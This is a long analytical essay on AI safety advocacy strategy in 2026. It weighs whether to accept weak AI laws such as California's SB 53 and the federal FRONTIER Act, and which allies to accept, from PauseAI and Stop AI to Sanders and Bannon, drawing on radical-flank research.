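Suppose, for illustration, that a weak law would cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point and a strong law would cut it by ten. If advocates reject the weak law, they have a chance p of getting the strong one in time. If they accept it, that chance becomes q, and they still have the weak law if the strong one never passes. Accepting then cuts the risk by an average of 10q + (1 − q) points, or 1 + 9q, and rejecting cuts it by an average of 10p. Accepting is therefore better if 1 + 9q is greater than 10p, and rejecting is better if it is less.

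In the critics' worst case, passing the weak law leaves the strong one with no chance (q = 0). Even then, the weak law is worth accepting if the strong law's chance without it (p) was below 10%. Someone who rejects a weak law for crowding out a better one therefore has to think the better one had at least a 10% chance. If p was 20%, accepting the weak law makes sense only if the strong one still has a chance of at least about 11% afterwards.

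Short timelines lower both p and q. Nobody can strengthen a weak law after the decisive moment has passed, but a strong law that needed five years would also have come too late, so the weak law can't have blocked it. The case for the weak law then depends on what it does by itself and how soon. An advocate who expects dangerous AI in 2028 should check when each duty starts before considering how a future Congress might extend it.

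This reasoning fails if the weak law does direct harm. Suppose a federal law brings the same one-point benefit but cancels state laws worth two points. The result is a net loss of one point unless a strong law follows. If the strong law had a 5% chance before, the weak law would have to raise that chance to about 14% to be worth having.

Campaigning also takes time, whether or not the bill passes, and a group that expects to have three years can't spare much of it for a minor bill.

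### What California got by settling for less

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and Elon Musk supported it. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from Congress.

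Anthropic asked for changes and got several of them that August. Wiener dropped a proposed state agency for advanced AI and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not fully endorse it. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, so its supporters had accepted a weaker version without getting a law. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it might give the public a false sense of security.

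Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener drew on their report for a narrower bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it a year after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. It imposes no duty of reasonable care, and before it passed, Wiener removed an audit requirement that would have begun in 2030. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI didn't endorse it, and asked Newsom to let companies comply with state rules by meeting federal or European standards.

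SB 53, in force since January 2026, has obvious weaknesses. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) approves of its light touch but says a company can comply by publishing a document with almost nothing in it. He gives the example of xAI, whose framework describes its safety practices only briefly and in general terms, although its founder often warns that superintelligence could end humanity. Even a company that does more can treat the law as a formality. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, takes this as proof that Anthropic will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real".

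It is hard to argue that SB 53 kept California from passing a stronger law. Governor Newsom had recently vetoed one, SB 1047, and his term runs until January 2027. Advocates who held out for SB 1047 would have had to wait more than two years from the veto for a governor who might sign it, and then longer for its duties to begin. Those who accepted SB 53 gave up a very small chance of a stronger law.

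California's SB 53 also gave advocates the foothold they wanted. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, finds that the transparency rules in New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are substantially the same as California's, and that a June 2026 federal draft contains parts of SB 53 copied almost word for word. Illinois went further by requiring independent audits, which Wiener had given up. But the companies choose and pay the Illinois auditors, and Bullock expects auditors to compete to be the least troublesome.

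All this happened within about a year of SB 53's passage, which is fast for legislation. But none of the laws yet lets a state stop a dangerous model before its release, so SB 53 has mainly led to more laws that are also only first steps.

### How footholds are lost

Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. The privacy group EPIC says the new version, which relies mainly on notices to consumers, dropped many important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The Colorado law mostly didn't address catastrophic risks, but its replacement shows that opponents can weaken a law after advocates have moved on to the next one.

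The federal government has been one of those opponents. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. In February 2026, the White House told the leader of the Utah Senate that a Republican transparency bill, HB 286, was "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back.

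Advocates who reject a federal bill in order to protect state laws should consider that those laws may not survive anyway, which makes them worth less than their text suggests.

### The price of the FRONTIER Act

Technology companies badly want preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Their trade group, the CCIA, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and estimated that overriding such laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, though Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's 2026 proposal for federal regulation specified preemption far more fully than the thresholds, measurements and assessment institutions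 needed to make the regulation work.

Companies have also sought preemption of state AI laws without accepting federal safety rules in return. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium came with no such rules, so opposing it was an easy choice for safety advocates.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would have set up federal transparency rules and licensed auditors, and blocked state laws on the development of AI models. The new duties and most of the block on state laws would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

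Bullock called this the best federal framework anyone had proposed and "net-negative as written". He liked its power to make detailed rules, which would let federal officials reject an empty safety framework like xAI's. He also argued that a government can't build expertise in days or months, so it should start before it needs to intervene. But he thought courts would read the clause replacing state laws too broadly. He would have considered it a very reasonable compromise to replace only the state laws on catastrophic risk.

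Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version as the FRONTIER Act. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places more duties on larger developers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an auditor each year to check that they had. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed verification organization, which could see unredacted records at any time. If that organization found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

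The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding of danger. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. Officials would no longer have to improvise with export controls, as they did against Anthropic in June 2026, and the company would get a hearing.

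In exchange, Obernolte and Trahan narrowed preemption but made it permanent. States could impose no "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The Foundation for American Innovation describes the federal framework as overriding new state laws, but Trahan's summary names existing statutes (SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois act) as targets of the clause. An advocate can't know whether she would be giving up those statutes too until a court decides.

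Several safety groups praised the bill with reservations. *What They’re Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, quotes Bullock calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". AVERI, which works on AI auditing, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

That request matters most to people with short timelines. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the group's president, Brad Carson, objected that a market of private auditors would take years to develop, while preemption would begin at once. Even on the bill's schedule, enactment on 1 March 2027 would have given the Commerce Department until late August to write the rules for licensing verification organizations. It could not have licensed any until those rules were written, and the organizations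 would still have had to hire staff before assessing a company. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, the states would have lost their powers in the months when those powers mattered most, while the federal replacement barely existed.

Carson also pointed out that developers would decide for themselves whether to release a risky model. A risk is acceptable under the standard if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, so a company that believed its model could cure cancer might accept a good deal of danger.

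In *AI #179 Part 2* on thezvi, Mowshowitz was reluctant to accept permanent preemption without getting a lot in return. He feared that nobody would enforce the rules if the official in charge took no interest. According to Trahan's summary, state attorneys general could opt in and sue over some violations, which partly addresses his concern, but they could enforce only the federal rules, however weak those turned out to be.

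The July bill went to two House committees and no further. The midterm elections then changed the negotiations over it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won majorities in the House and the Senate. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a new version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. By early December, she hadn't published the text, and Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes.

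A better version of the July bill was offered within four months, so refusing to endorse the original now looks shrewd. But the better offer came mainly because Democrats won an election, which nobody could have counted on in July. The new version also isn't law. It may lose its Republican sponsor, and President Trump, who can veto it, is in office until January 2029. An advocate who expects catastrophe in 2028 may have held out for a good bill that can't pass by then, when the mediocre one could have passed.

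### An agreement with no enforcement at all

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

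Voluntary commitments are the weakest kind of regulation an advocate could face. Their only direct benefit is whatever companies do that they wouldn't have done otherwise, and the White House commitments of 2023 showed how hard that is to measure. They could still crowd out a law if officials treat the signatures as a reason not to act.

On the other hand, the accord doesn't stop states from legislating or Congress from making the same promises legally binding. A company that has publicly accepted an outside auditor will find it harder to tell Congress that outside audits are impossible. Advocates can cite the accord to make this point without praising it, and they have no reason to spend months campaigning against a document that any signatory can ignore.

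### Asking for more

In June, Amodei said that disclosure laws were no longer enough and asked for binding regulation. He wanted governments to require rigorous tests of the most capable models and to block or reverse the release of any that failed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His second essay on pacing, in November, set out five minimum elements for federal legislation, including independently audited risk assessments, testing before release and embedded evaluators.

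He added conditions about what a law must not override. Any federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", as Mowshowitz quotes him on thezvi, with states free to go further in most areas. He also said companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have followed every regulation. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would fail the first condition, though Trahan's November summary would come much closer to meeting it.

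Mowshowitz agrees about preemption and liability but doubts that the rest would constrain companies much. The leading companies already test their models and let outsiders test some of them. He can't think of a risk-report requirement that xAI or Meta couldn't meet with a document that reveals very little. Anthropic would also lose less than a careless rival if Congress required every company to do what Anthropic already does. That self-interest doesn't make the proposal bad, but advocates shouldn't limit their demands to the minimum Anthropic proposes.

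Katja Grace argued in November 2026 that over-regulation is the smaller danger. One reason to agree is that legislators can relax a rule that proves too strict, after some delay to medicines and loss of income, but they can't reverse an extinction. If timelines are short, there is also less time to discover a lax rule's faults before they cause harm. This is a good argument for asking for more than seems necessary, but it doesn't settle whether advocates should reject a weaker bill, since defeating it leaves AI even less regulated.

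Advocates who hold out for an international pause, such as MIRI and PauseAI, have the more basic objection that a disclosure law allows a company to build a dangerous system once it has described the danger. Even the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would stop one model at a time for three months, but these advocates want every country to stop for as long as necessary.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian countries might get to powerful AI first. Mowshowitz takes him to mean a pause by America alone, and wants him to say whether he would support one that included everybody. A pause has a little support in Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) mentions William Lawrence, newly elected in Michigan, who called for a pause during his campaign.

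To enforce a pause, a government would need to know who was training large models, and it would need competent inspectors and the legal power to stop a training run. The FRONTIER Act would provide an early version of all three. Holdouts therefore have reason to want these capabilities in place even if they despise the standard the act would enforce. They should worry, however, that the July bill, according to Trahan's summary, would make emergency orders the only way any federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. A later president who wanted a longer halt for that reason could find that Congress had already ruled it out.

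The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, is an easier case. It would make big AI companies keep the ability to shut down their systems, and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it covers only systems offered to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. Mowshowitz adds that a new system would start out uncovered, because coverage depends on the previous year's revenue. But the bill overrides no state law, so someone who wants a pause loses nothing if it passes, and Mowshowitz fully supports it.

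### Working for the government

A weak statute can become a fairly strong one if capable officials write the detailed rules. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to define the minimum contents of a safety framework, the conditions for licensing auditors, and the changes to a model that trigger new duties. A few well-informed staff could determine whether audits are serious or just paperwork. On a short timeline, those staff would have to be in their jobs already or able to start within weeks.

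Staff of a government institute don't own shares in the companies they study or depend on them for a salary. They can brief ministers and officials who wouldn't read a report by an advocacy group. CAISI still needs the companies' cooperation to see their models early, but legislation could change that.

The power to regulate could also go to another office. The June draft would have taken CAISI out of the standards agency that houses it, authorized $100 million a year for it, and put it in charge of the auditors. The July bill put a new Under Secretary of Commerce in charge of them instead, and Mowshowitz complained that CAISI had been shut out. Someone who joined CAISI in June to help regulate AI companies could have found by August that she would only be advising the regulator. Bullock adds that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical about AI safety, and staff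 can't enforce much if their superiors don't want to.

The greater drawback is that working in government limits what staff can say. The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and the Civil Service Code forbids its staff to disclose official information without permission, even after they leave. In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal a company's trade secrets without legal authority. Federal employees may speak about public affairs as private citizens, but the Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the First Amendment doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their duties.

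An official who finds that a new model can hide its intentions may be able to tell a minister within the hour, but she can't tell a newspaper which model it was or how she found out. She also can't campaign for a tougher bill while her department is defending a weaker one. METR's embedded team has no official powers, but it has the right to publish. An official who expects to be ignored would probably do more good there, while one whose minister listens should stay and leave public criticism to people who are free to make it.

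Officials also depend on company employees to tell them what the tests miss. Bullock found that the June draft protected those employees only if they reported a breach of federal law, although legal work on AI could also endanger the public. According to Carson's group, the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Legislators would give up little by adding better protection, and it would help however soon advanced AI arrives, so it is a sensible demand for advocates to make in return for their support.

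### Opposing a clause, opposing a bill

An advocate who dislikes a bill can decline to endorse it without campaigning against it. This protects her reputation and does little harm to the bill. She can still answer questions from the sponsor's staff, who may be more interested in an expert whose support they don't have.

Campaigning against the bill is a much bigger step. It uses money and favours, and puts her on the same side as companies that want no regulation. If she wins, there may be no law at all in the time she thinks is left. The Australian Greens took this kind of risk when they helped vote down a carbon scheme in 2009. She should therefore campaign against a bill only if it would leave people less safe than no bill, not just because it is weak.

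An advocate can also campaign against a single clause. ArcaMax reports that while the June draft was under discussion, Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. In July, the group credited her with fixing some of the problems it had raised and listed those that remained. Bullock also explained in writing which version of the clause he would support. The critics don't deserve all the credit for the November rewrite, which came sixteen days after the election, but by then they had already told Trahan what a better clause should contain.

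To help decide which clauses are worth this effort, the advocate should ask what it would take to undo the harmful part of a bill, and whether anyone could do it before dangerous AI arrives.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it would take to undo or improve it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | California can strengthen it in any session |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act | Freeze on state laws lapses after three years |
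| FRONTIER Act (July text) | In committee, sponsor rewriting it | Congress must pass another law |
| FRONTIER Act (November summary) | No bill text published | States can go further at once |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | States can go further at once |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Congress or a state can replace it with law |

The answer depends on the timeline. A three-year freeze that began in early 2027 would end in early 2030. Someone who expects AGI around 2050 could tolerate that as an experiment, but for someone who expects AI to take over its own research in 2027 or 2028, the freeze would be effectively permanent. Fiefia told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

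Refusing to support a weak bill has to pass the same test. If the bill dies, its supporters may get another chance in the next Congress, but the government won't have hired and trained the officials the bill provided for in the meantime. An advocate with a short timeline should worry as much about losing those two years as about a bad clause.

AVERI's condition that state laws stay in force until their federal replacement works deals with much of the problem, because it prevents a gap between the two. Advocates could tell Trahan that they will endorse the bill if state laws stand until the first licensed auditors have completed an assessment, and will campaign against it if preemption is permanent and starts the day the president signs it.

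## Should safety advocates refuse other critics of AI as allies?

Few safety groups could win a fight over a federal bill alone. The people who might help them include protesters who chain doors shut, researchers who study biased hiring software, neighbours of planned data centres, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon. All of them want tighter control over AI companies, but many want it for other reasons, and some would be embarrassing allies.

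An advocate who thinks she has three years can't build a mass movement in that time, so an existing one is more useful to her. But she also has less time to recover if an ally does something terrible.

### Why PauseAI US won't work with Stop AI

Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, met through PauseAI. According to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026), they bonded over the idea of civil resistance, which PauseAI doesn't allow. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman that she "kicked them out" (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026).

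Elmore's group worked with Kirchner once, on a protest outside OpenAI in February 2024, when he was organizing under the name No AGI. It has never worked with Stop AI, because that group's founders wanted to do things like chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. PauseAI US lists its precautions in a statement included in a forum post that reprints WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. Volunteers sign an agreement to follow the law and remain nonviolent. Organizers check every sign for anything that might suggest violence, such as a picture of blood, and one volunteer makes sure the protest doesn't obstruct the sidewalk.

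Stop AI's founders broke the law partly because they expected extinction soon. In October 2024, Kirchner, one of the founders, told a podcast that a criminal record wouldn't matter if everyone was going to be dead in a few years. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a persistent critic of people who warn of extinction, quotes him in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. A short timeline does reduce the consequences he would face later in life, but harm to other people is just as bad however little time is left.

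Stop AI says that in November 2025 Kirchner assaulted a member who refused him access to the group's money, and that he said things that made the victim fear he would get a weapon and use it on AI company staff. Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, says he told a friend it was too late for nonviolence. Stop AI expelled him and informed the police. On 21 November, its members found his home unlocked and empty. Callers told the police that he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices, and the company told its San Francisco staff to stay inside and to remove their badges before leaving. Kirchner was still missing months later, so he has not answered these accusations.

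PauseAI US had kept away from Stop AI from the start, but that didn't protect it from suspicion when someone tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home in April 2026. The 20-year-old suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. The group said none of them explicitly called for violence. He had also joined Stop AI's forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says the answer was a firm yes, and that he stopped posting there afterward. Both groups condemned the attack. PauseAI called such acts morally wrong and contrary to its aims in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*.

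Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that when prominent people insist extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if a young, anxious follower does something extreme. She objects to the forecast itself, so PauseAI US couldn't satisfy her by choosing its allies more carefully. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on these groups merely for existing, and warns that ignoring people's concerns can make some of them more extreme. Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI says peaceful organizing gives people something to do other than violence. We can't tell from one attack which of them is right, but anyone who tells the public that time is short should also explain what people can lawfully do about it.

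Some people in AI safety deal with Stop AI anyway. Wynd Kaufmyn, one of its organizers, stood trial in 2026 for blocking OpenAI's doors. She planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs the nonprofit Evitable, spoke at her press conference and urged nonviolent direct action. Kaufmyn was later jailed, according to IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026). A moderate unwilling to go as far as Krueger could still offer to testify that the danger is real. An expert witness doesn't have to approve of a blockade, so moderates could help in this way without forming an alliance.

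Stop AI has been at least as quick to refuse others, including people who share its fear of extinction. Its protesters have shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, the deep-learning pioneer who warns of catastrophe from AI, and its social media accounts have attacked Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yet one of its most prominent supporters, according to Transformer, is Émile Torres, a leading critic of the safety movement who has called effective altruism "sort of a cult".

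### Wanting a pause without endorsing PauseAI

PauseAI stays within the law, but many people who would welcome a pause still don't endorse the group. Some think it wants the more responsible companies to stop on their own, which they believe would only help less responsible competitors. PauseAI's international leaders say they want a binding treaty and that a unilateral pause is not a long-term solution. The objection rests partly on a misunderstanding, but PauseAI's protests outside individual companies are likely to encourage it.

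Others dislike PauseAI's manner. A critic in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI* watched a video of members chanting that various AI companies "suck" and found it juvenile and unlikely to build the relationships that change requires. But in *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, someone who attended PauseAI's conference reports finding the group's strategy more reasonable than expected and moving towards supporting it. Critics who know PauseAI only from videos of protests might do well to attend a meeting before judging the group.

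A public figure can also agree with PauseAI but stay away from it for tactical reasons. Fournes, who helps lead PauseAI, says that people like Bengio deliberately keep some distance to protect a middle-ground position. Bengio advises governments, and some officials might discount his advice if they saw him at a protest. PauseAI loses a famous supporter, but sceptics may trust Bengio when he speaks for its cause.

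Some sceptics fear a popular campaign would stop the wrong things. One compares it with the movement against nuclear weapons and nuclear power, which he thinks did little to get rid of the weapons but blocked a good deal of clean electricity. Campaigners against AI could make a similar mistake if they delayed useful medical software while the race to superintelligence continued. PauseAI knows its members have different priorities. One member estimates in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances. The group still tries to keep its message to politicians and journalists on extinction.

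None of these people has to oppose PauseAI. They can support another group, or start one with demands and manners they prefer. But PauseAI spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, while the Future of Life Institute, its largest funder, spent $17 million in 2024 alone. More money might produce the more professional version of PauseAI that some people are waiting for.

### Present harms and future ones

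Researchers in AI ethics have their own reasons to refuse an alliance. Some think talk of extinction distracts from who is accountable for present harms, as Texas Public Radio explains. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called in an open letter for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru and three co-authors replied that the real harms come from what people and companies do with AI now. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing the exploitation of workers.

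Evidence suggests that the public can worry about both the existential dangers and the immediate harms of AI, contrary to the simplest version of this charge. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about existential dangers became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

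The charge that warnings about future disasters draw attention away from present harms is harder to answer for legislators than for the public, because legislators can hold only so many hearings and pass only so many bills. A law about models that cost $100 million to train doesn't help someone who was rejected for a job by a cheap screening program. Companies may also prefer discussing a hypothetical disaster to discussing a lawsuit over something that has already happened. Surveys of the public can't show whether legislators who spend time on one kind of bill spend less on the other.

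A short timeline makes the disagreement over priorities worse. A safety advocate who expects catastrophe in 2028 considers it an immediate harm and may see a dispute over hiring software as a distraction. But an ethics researcher who rejects the forecast has no reason to accept that ranking. If the advocate needs the researcher's support within months, there probably isn't time to persuade her about superintelligence first, so the advocate has to propose something that is worthwhile even if the forecast is wrong.

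The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people settle on a particular decision without agreeing on the principles behind it. Two judges, for example, may reach the same verdict for different reasons. In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed using such agreements in AI policy, so that researchers concerned with near-term problems and those concerned with long-term problems could work together on selected policies while keeping their own perspectives.

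Whistleblower protection is an obvious cause for safety advocates and other critics of AI to share. An employee who learns that her company hid evidence of racial bias needs the same protection as one who learns that it hid evidence of deception by a model. Incident reporting and outside audits could also serve both groups, but only if the rules cover both kinds of problem. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations would leave out most of the software that ethics researchers worry about, so they would have little reason to campaign for the Act.

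Such agreements are hardest to keep when the partners have to bargain. Suppose Congress offers strict rules on catastrophic risk in return for overriding state laws on discrimination by AI. A safety advocate with a two-year timeline may be tempted to accept, and her partners would be right to feel betrayed if she did. The two camps could promise each other in advance not to trade away laws the other depends on. Charlie Bullock's suggested compromise on the June draft would have been consistent with such a promise, because it would have overridden only state laws on catastrophic risk.

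### Sanders, Carlson and Bannon

Before 2026, much of the American left distrusted safety advocates as well as AI companies. Jasmine Sun, a writer who appeared on the podcast ChinaTalk in September 2026, said the left saw both as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe and suspected that talk of AI risk was marketing. Many journalists she knew thought the warnings too speculative. She credits Sanders with persuading more people than anyone else that the risk was real, and thinks the Hugging Face attack made a difference because it had actually happened.

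Safety advocates were hesitant too. Sun described a debate among effective altruists over whether to engage with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, who disagrees with them about many other things and isn't known for rigour. The more technocratic safety advocates were also unsure whether to talk to Sanders and whether a mass movement would do more harm than good. By September, Nate Soares of MIRI had appeared on Carlson's show and Daniel Kokotajlo on Joe Rogan's.

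An interview is one of the weakest forms of cooperation. Soares could explain the danger to Carlson's audience without endorsing Carlson, and few of those viewers would have heard him at an academic conference. The main risk is that people who dislike Carlson will associate the cause with him. For someone with a short timeline, the audience is probably worth that risk, because she has no time to build her own. The benefit may be limited, though, since Sun herself doubted that anyone would treat AI as one of their top five issues when voting.

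Sanders and Bannon went further when they spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington that month. They agreed that the government should restrict AI development and hold companies to account. Sanders wanted an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence, and a treaty with China to avoid an arms race. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI technology, saying, "We should quarantine now every aspect of the ecosystem."

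Bannon's position has some logic. AI companies often say that they can't slow down because China would win, and he asked the audience why Americans were letting the Chinese Communist Party drive them. If a quarantine held China back, the United States could slow down with less risk of being overtaken. Negotiators could also offer to relax the quarantine in return for a treaty. But a treaty would require the two countries to share information and let each other check what their largest data centres are doing, and Bannon wants to sever such ties. China's leaders might also conclude that the United States was trying to win the race rather than end it.

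How much this conflict matters depends on what the alliance is for. An advocate who wants a national regulator can work with both men this year and leave the dispute over China for later. One who wants a global pause can't put off that dispute for long, because she needs China's agreement and a treaty takes time to negotiate. If she expects dangerous AI in 2028, helping Bannon's faction set China policy could prevent the only outcome she thinks is safe. She can still appear beside him to demand a regulator, as long as she says publicly that she wants a treaty.

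A coalition with both Sanders and Bannon looks less partisan than one with either alone. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism, and a Defense Department post contrasted it with "Americanism". That attack may persuade fewer conservatives if Bannon and safety advocates are making similar demands. Refusing every compromised ally can be disastrous, as the German Communists found after they treated the Social Democrats as their main enemy. Accepting Bannon's help on one bill doesn't commit anyone to his views on immigration.

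### Do radicals help moderates?

Sociologists call the effect of a movement's radicals on its moderates the radical flank effect. It is positive if the radicals make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, and negative if people blame the moderates for what the radicals do.

Herbert Haines found in 1984 that moderate black civil rights organizations in the United States received more outside money as radical ones gained prominence between 1957 and 1970. Two of the organizations he studied wouldn't release complete records, so nearly half of his income figures were estimated or missing, but he had good data on moderate groups such as the NAACP. The timing doesn't prove that the radicals caused the increase, since donors may have been responding to the movement's growing success.

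An experiment can deal with the second problem. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two, both with American participants. In the first, 1,116 people read about an animal rights group. Depending on the version, the group wanted either to improve factory farms or to end all use of animals, and it either held peaceful marches or took extreme actions, such as blocking traffic, dousing meat trucks with blood and entrails, and in some cases advocating violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated their support for it. In the second experiment, 1,656 people did much the same with two climate groups, the radical one having damaged property and thrown stones at the cars of fossil fuel employees.

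The moderate groups gained slightly from other groups' radical tactics. Average support for the moderate animal rights group was 5.25 on a seven-point scale among people who read about radical tactics, compared with 5.01 among those who read about peaceful ones. For the moderate climate group, it was 73.15 out of 100, compared with 69.31. Both differences are about 0.14 of a standard deviation. At that size, a random person who read about radical tactics would be more supportive than a random person who read about peaceful ones about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

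In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderate group's gain. Support for animal rights and climate policies in general didn't change measurably in either experiment.

Radical aims had no clear effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. This weakens the argument that demands for a pause will make a transparency law look modest. PauseAI has a radical aim and lawful tactics, so if the result carries over to AI, its demands alone will do little to improve the public image of more moderate groups. The demands might still affect legislators, who bargain over demands more than the public does.

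Both experiments had features that favoured a positive result. Participants read about one group straight after the other, which makes a contrast easy to notice, and nobody tried to persuade them that the two were the same. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that more time between the descriptions, or a determined opponent, could weaken or even reverse the effect. Neither experiment tested whether a moderate group would be better off alone, because both always compared a radical group with a peaceful one.

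Later studies are broadly consistent with a small benefit. In *The Radical Flank* (2024), Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave people invented newspaper articles about movements that were entirely peaceful, entirely violent or mixed. In the first study, 485 people read about a campaign over sustainable food at a British university, and a radical flank increased support for the moderates. In the second, 455 people read about an American anti-fracking movement, and the effect was instead a drop in support for the radicals. People who sympathized with the cause reacted more strongly to the tactics.

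Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from about 50% to 53%. The study had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the protest, so other news, such as coverage of the United Nations climate conference taking place at the same time, could explain part of the rise.

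None of these studies concerned AI, and all except Haines's measured opinions or stated intentions rather than whether advocates won legislation. An advocate with a short timeline should discount them further, because even a real gain in public sympathy may take years to affect legislation. The effect is also too small to justify deliberately creating a radical group, though it suggests that moderates need not be alarmed by every disruptive protest.

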